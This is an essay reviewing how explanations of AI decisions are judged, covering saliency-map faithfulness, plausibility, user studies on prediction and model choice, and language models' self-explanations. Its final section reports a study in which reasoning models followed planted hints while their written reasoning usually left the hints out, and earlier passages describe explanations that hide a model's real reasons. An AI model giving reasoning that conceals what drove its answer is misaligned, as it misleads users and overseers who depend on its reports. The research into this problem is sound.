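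The comparison with test accuracy also shows that the argument justifies omissions but not errors. A reported accuracy of 95% leaves out a great deal, but it is false if the network is right only 80% of the time. A map can likewise leave out small contributions and still be accurate, but not if it highlights a goldfinch's tail that the network ignored. Boggust and colleagues define faithfulness as how "fully and accurately" a map reflects the model. They show that no map can do so fully, but maps can still be judged on their accuracy.

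Some of the trade-offs they allow are risky for this reason. They suggest that guided backpropagation might suit someone who wants to compare a model's behaviour on different inputs, because its maps depend on the input, though not much on the model. But its map of the panda hardly changed when Nie and colleagues made VGG-16 output "busby", so someone who relied on such maps would mostly be comparing the photographs rather than the model's behaviour.

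### Different questions about the same picture

A stronger argument for starting with people is that they ask different questions, which have different correct answers. Suppose a network scores "sports car" as 3 × wheels + 2 × low roofline, and "convertible" as 3 × wheels + 2 × open top. For a photograph with wheels and a low roofline, the wheels contribute most to the sports car score. But they add the same amount to both scores, so it is the roofline that explains why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible". A map that highlights the wheels therefore correctly shows what contributed most to the sports car score, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the network didn't choose "convertible".

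In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sort such questions by whether they involve a comparison ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?") or not ("Why husky?"), and by whether they concern specific classes or a whole group, such as dogs. They propose four measures for cases that the usual tests neglect. For the sports car and the convertible, they remove the highlighted parts of the photograph step by step and record how far the convertible's probability exceeds the sports car's.

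These are still measures of faithfulness, because the network's response determines the score even though the user chooses the question. The comparison of ten methods did not measure whether people thought the maps had answered their questions. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop, did best. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.07 on the sports car type of question, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients.

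The same method ranked only third on an older measure of comparative explanations. Elisha and colleagues had given technical reasons to distrust that measure, such as its reliance on a threshold. But they also called the result inconsistent with the method's "focused and contrastive visual behavior", and so judged a test of faithfulness by whether it favours maps that look right.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They imagine a system that recommends changing a patient's medication and explains itself with scores such as +0.15 for kidney function and −0.08 for blood pressure. A nurse wants to know why the change makes sense for this patient, which the scores do not explain. Meske and colleagues call systems that answer such questions "Explanatory AI", and propose that these systems favour accounts that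 are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

In interviews with six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care, the nurses wanted concrete examples and plain language, and none asked how the algorithm worked. Some also wanted help with wording their records, which can serve as evidence in an audit. They need this help, but a text that helps a nurse defend a decision may not help anyone check whether the decision was right.

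The version of the paper accepted in September 2026 lists plausibility, fidelity, factual truth and agreement with professional knowledge as separate requirements, so an explanation that users find plausible can still fail the others. Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to be less complete by leaving out minor factors if the stakes are low enough, but they never allow misrepresentation, which is giving reasons that the underlying evidence does not support.

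An explanation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose the system recommends a lower dose because it has learned to associate lower doses with one ward, but the explanation given is that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. That explanation may be medically sound and convincing to the nurse, but it hides the reason for the recommendation. If it is supposed to describe the system's decision, it fails Meske and colleagues' fidelity requirement. They also allow explanations that teach medicine without describing any model's decision. Those can be judged like a textbook, as long as readers know which kind of explanation they are reading.

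### What people infer from a sensible explanation

Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility should not be a goal at all. Their case rests on how people use one another's explanations.

1. People assume that an explanation truthfully describes how the system reached its answer.
2. They also expect sensible reasons to accompany correct answers and poor reasons to accompany wrong ones.
3. If designers optimise explanations for plausibility alone, wrong answers come with reasons that look as sensible as those for correct answers.
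4. The explanation then no longer helps people recognise a wrong answer.
5. People who notice this lose trust in the system even when it is right, and people who don't notice trust it too much.
6. Someone who accepts every answer does no better than the system would alone, so the explanations have not improved the decisions.

Explanations that look better to users can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor working without it would be right in 70%. The explanations look sensible for 90% of the system's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The doctor accepts those answers and decides the other cases alone. If the doctor is still right in 70% of those other cases, about 87% of all decisions are correct, which is better than either would do alone. Designers then change the explanations so that 95% look sensible, whether the answer is right or wrong.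 The doctor now accepts nearly every answer, and the share of correct decisions falls to 79.5%.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. *HIVE* (2022), a set of user studies by Kim, Meister and colleagues, gives that premise some support. In these studies, explanations led people to trust a network's predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people had difficulty using the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues cite other studies in which plausible explanations increased trust, but theirs is a position paper without experiments.

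The third premise applies only to designers who ignore whether the answer is correct, but the problem in the fourth can arise without them. If a network uses the whole bird to classify an image and labels a canary "goldfinch", a perfectly faithful map highlights the bird. The map looks sensible even though the answer is wrong and nobody has optimised anything for plausibility.

Jin and colleagues' account of heatmaps helps explain why. A heatmap of a brain tumour connects a highlighted region directly to the grade the model gave. The doctor has to supply the steps in between, for instance that the region shows a bright rim and that a bright rim indicates a high-grade tumour. This is easy when the region is familiar but almost impossible when it isn't. Jin and colleagues conclude that designers should change the explanation's form to include the missing steps, rather than change its content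 to agree with the doctor. A description of what the network detected in the canary might have revealed the mistake.

Jin and colleagues would also measure how closely the plausibility of explanations correlates with the correctness of the model's answers. But a method that highlights nouns for correct answers and punctuation for wrong ones, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, would score very well on this measure without describing the model. Jin and colleagues exclude such methods by also requiring explanations to be truthful. Even so, an explanation can lower the score by revealing something important. If a network correctly labels a husky because of the background, a developer would want to see a map that shows this, but the map would lower the score because it looks odd next to a correct answer.

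Jin and colleagues conclude that optimising for plausibility is "always ineffective", but their argument applies only to changes in the explanation. If developers instead train the model to use evidence that doctors recognise, a truthful explanation becomes easier to follow. Jin and colleagues object that this training may reduce accuracy. It can, but Fel and colleagues' image networks became more accurate as they agreed more with people.

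Jin and colleagues also consider it unethical to make explanations plausible merely to win trust, because users do not know that the usual link between good reasons and good answers is missing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the possible harm with a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Developers have trained the word-selecting part of a two-part classifier to pick the words people would mark. That part could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". The explanation would look reasonable but hide that the decision was based on a country's name, so anyone who disputed the decision would be arguing about the wrong word.

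### Predicting what a network will do

Whether an explanation helps people is separate from whether they like it, and researchers can test whether it helps without asking for opinions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and measured how well they could learn to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the network's answer and an attribution map for each, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could reveal the answer even if participants had learned nothing about the network.

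In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half of its answers were wrong, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would do badly. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the answers were wrong.

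One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of what tends to catch the human eye in a picture, made without the network. Each group had about 30 people. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests, and an asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no map.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| What catches the eye | 59 | 77 | 56 |
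| Gradient | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83* | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75* | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant benefit on both of the first two tasks. That conclusion depends on the significance threshold. Grad-CAM helped much more than SmoothGrad with the huskies and wolves, and on the leaves it did almost as well as integrated gradients, whose benefit was significant. Grad-CAM's average gain across the two tasks was larger than SmoothGrad's.

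The noisy gradient map was among the least useful for the animals but among the best for the leaves. A coarse blob over the snow may be enough to show that a network uses the background, but the leaves differ in fine details such as veins and edges. A developer who rejected the gradient map because it looked noisy would have lost one of the best maps for the leaves.

The maps did not help with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because maps show which parts of an image influence the network, but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, people still do not know whether the network responds to the ears' shape, colour or size. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Jin and colleagues found the same gap in heatmaps of tumours.

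They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deletion. The most useful methods did not have the best deletion scores, and if anything, more useful methods scored slightly worse. Developers therefore cannot use deletion scores to predict which maps will help people. Deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it tests networks on pictures with holes in them, so faithfulness itself may still help people.

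In 2020, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, had reported less benefit. The maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new pictures.

### Choosing between two models

Predicting a network's answers differs from the decisions people make at work. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine learning experience two more realistic tasks. In one, they chose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One network had been trained on pictures with the wrong labels, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, they predicted whether a network would change its answer if someone blurred a region covering 36% of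 the picture.

The researchers chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because these produced the simplest maps, with the fewest highlighted regions and the least noise. They also drew artificial "oracle" maps by simple rules, so that most questions with the same answer had the same pattern of highlights, which nearly revealed the answer. Some participants saw maps only with the 32 example pictures, and others also saw them with the test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

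| | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant, even for the oracle. Im and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could also have missed fairly large ones. The percentages fit groups of about six people. For example, 67.8% is 61 correct answers out of 90, which is the total if six people answer 15 questions each. With groups of that size and the researchers' strict threshold, a method needed to raise accuracy by roughly 18 percentage points to count as significant. SmoothGrad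 raised it by 12 points in Colin and colleagues' husky task, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Participants' written comments about the networks are more revealing. Of those who saw oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned that one network mistook cars or other vehicles for its target, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no maps, but the oracle group's choices were not significantly better. In the blur task, the network did not change its answer if it had found no bus or train before the blurring. This rule was noticed by 83.3% of participants without maps, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. One person who saw Grad-CAM maps thought the network was looking for streaks of similar colour. The groups were tiny, but the gap is large enough to suggest that maps can distract people from evidence they would otherwise use, such as the network's answers.

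### Usefulness as a third standard

These studies do not support judging explanations by how plausible they look. The maps of what catches the eye in a photograph did not clearly help people with any of Colin and colleagues' tasks. In the husky task, a map that always highlighted the animal would look sensible but lead people to learn the wrong rule. To predict a network that often makes mistakes, people need correct information about it in a form they can use.

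Usefulness is still a separate standard from faithfulness. A map of the foxes' ears can be correct without helping anyone predict the answer, while the highlighted nouns and punctuation marks would be useful but unfaithful. Colin and colleagues describe the first problem as a trade-off between completeness and understandability, and expect the most useful explanations to lie between the two. Their test also guards against the second problem, because participants had to apply what they had learned to pictures without maps.

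In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that interpretability tools should be judged by whether they help with problems engineers care about, such as finding and fixing a model's flaws, and that a striking picture or story about a network is not enough. This test is stricter than asking whether users are satisfied, and it can also provide evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose an explanation indicates that a network recognises wolves by the snow around them. If developers add photographs of wolves on grass to the training set and the errors on such photographs disappear, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. Adding more photographs of wolves on snow instead would be a useful comparison, because any extra training might reduce the errors.

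But usefulness cannot replace tests of faithfulness. A failure in a user study may come from the map, from how people read it, or from a task that is too easy or too hard, as in the caption experiment. A success may not carry over to another task, as the gradient's results for animals and leaves show. People can also easily find an explanation useful for the wrong reason. If convincing explanations lead a doctor to accept more of an accurate system's answers, the doctor will make better decisions on average, even if the explanations are invented. The harm appears only with patients for whom the system is wrong.

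### Explanations that language models write

This matters more when the explanation is fluent text. When asked, a language model can justify its answer or write out its reasoning before it answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of self-explanation as highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

It is unsurprising that self-explanations sound plausible, since developers train language models to give coherent and helpful responses, and the models also tend to agree with their users. The usual ratings may exaggerate this plausibility, because researchers often ask people without the relevant expertise. Medical terms may impress a lay reader even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as nonsense. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong,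 which is the situation Jin and colleagues warned about.

There are two reasons to doubt that a model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. The model writes the explanation in the same way as any other text, without a separate record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made. These reasons don't prove that every self-explanation is false. If the model writes its reasoning before the answer, that reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to produce the answer, so it can at least influence the result.

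Testing this is difficult. A common method is to delete the words that the explanation identifies as important and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may answer from general knowledge when the words are missing, refuse to respond to an odd-looking text, or give different answers to the same text on different runs. They recommend repeating the runs and separately measuring how sensitive the model is to small changes to the text, such as a missing comma. Still, if a model labels a film review negative just as reliably after the word "dull" is deleted, an explanation that attributes the label to that word probably overstates its importance.

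Planting a known influence avoids some of these problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, readers would have seen reasoning that left out something that had probably changed the answer, even if they found it convincing. The test covers only one kind of influence, and newer models may behave differently.

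Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They still require explanations to be faithful, because in their view an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

Yet elsewhere in the same paper, they suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of what the model did. The two positions are consistent only if they apply to different uses of explanations. If a model advises stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is too high, a doctor can check that reason against the blood test and the guidelines. If the argument is sound, the doctor can act on it even if the model reached its advice in some other way.

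By contrast, an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats patients from one clinic differently needs an accurate account of what influenced the model, or a comparison of its advice for patients who differ only in where they were treated. A good argument about potassium does not help here, because the blood tests may support every piece of advice the auditor checks while the model consistently overlooks similar results from that clinic.
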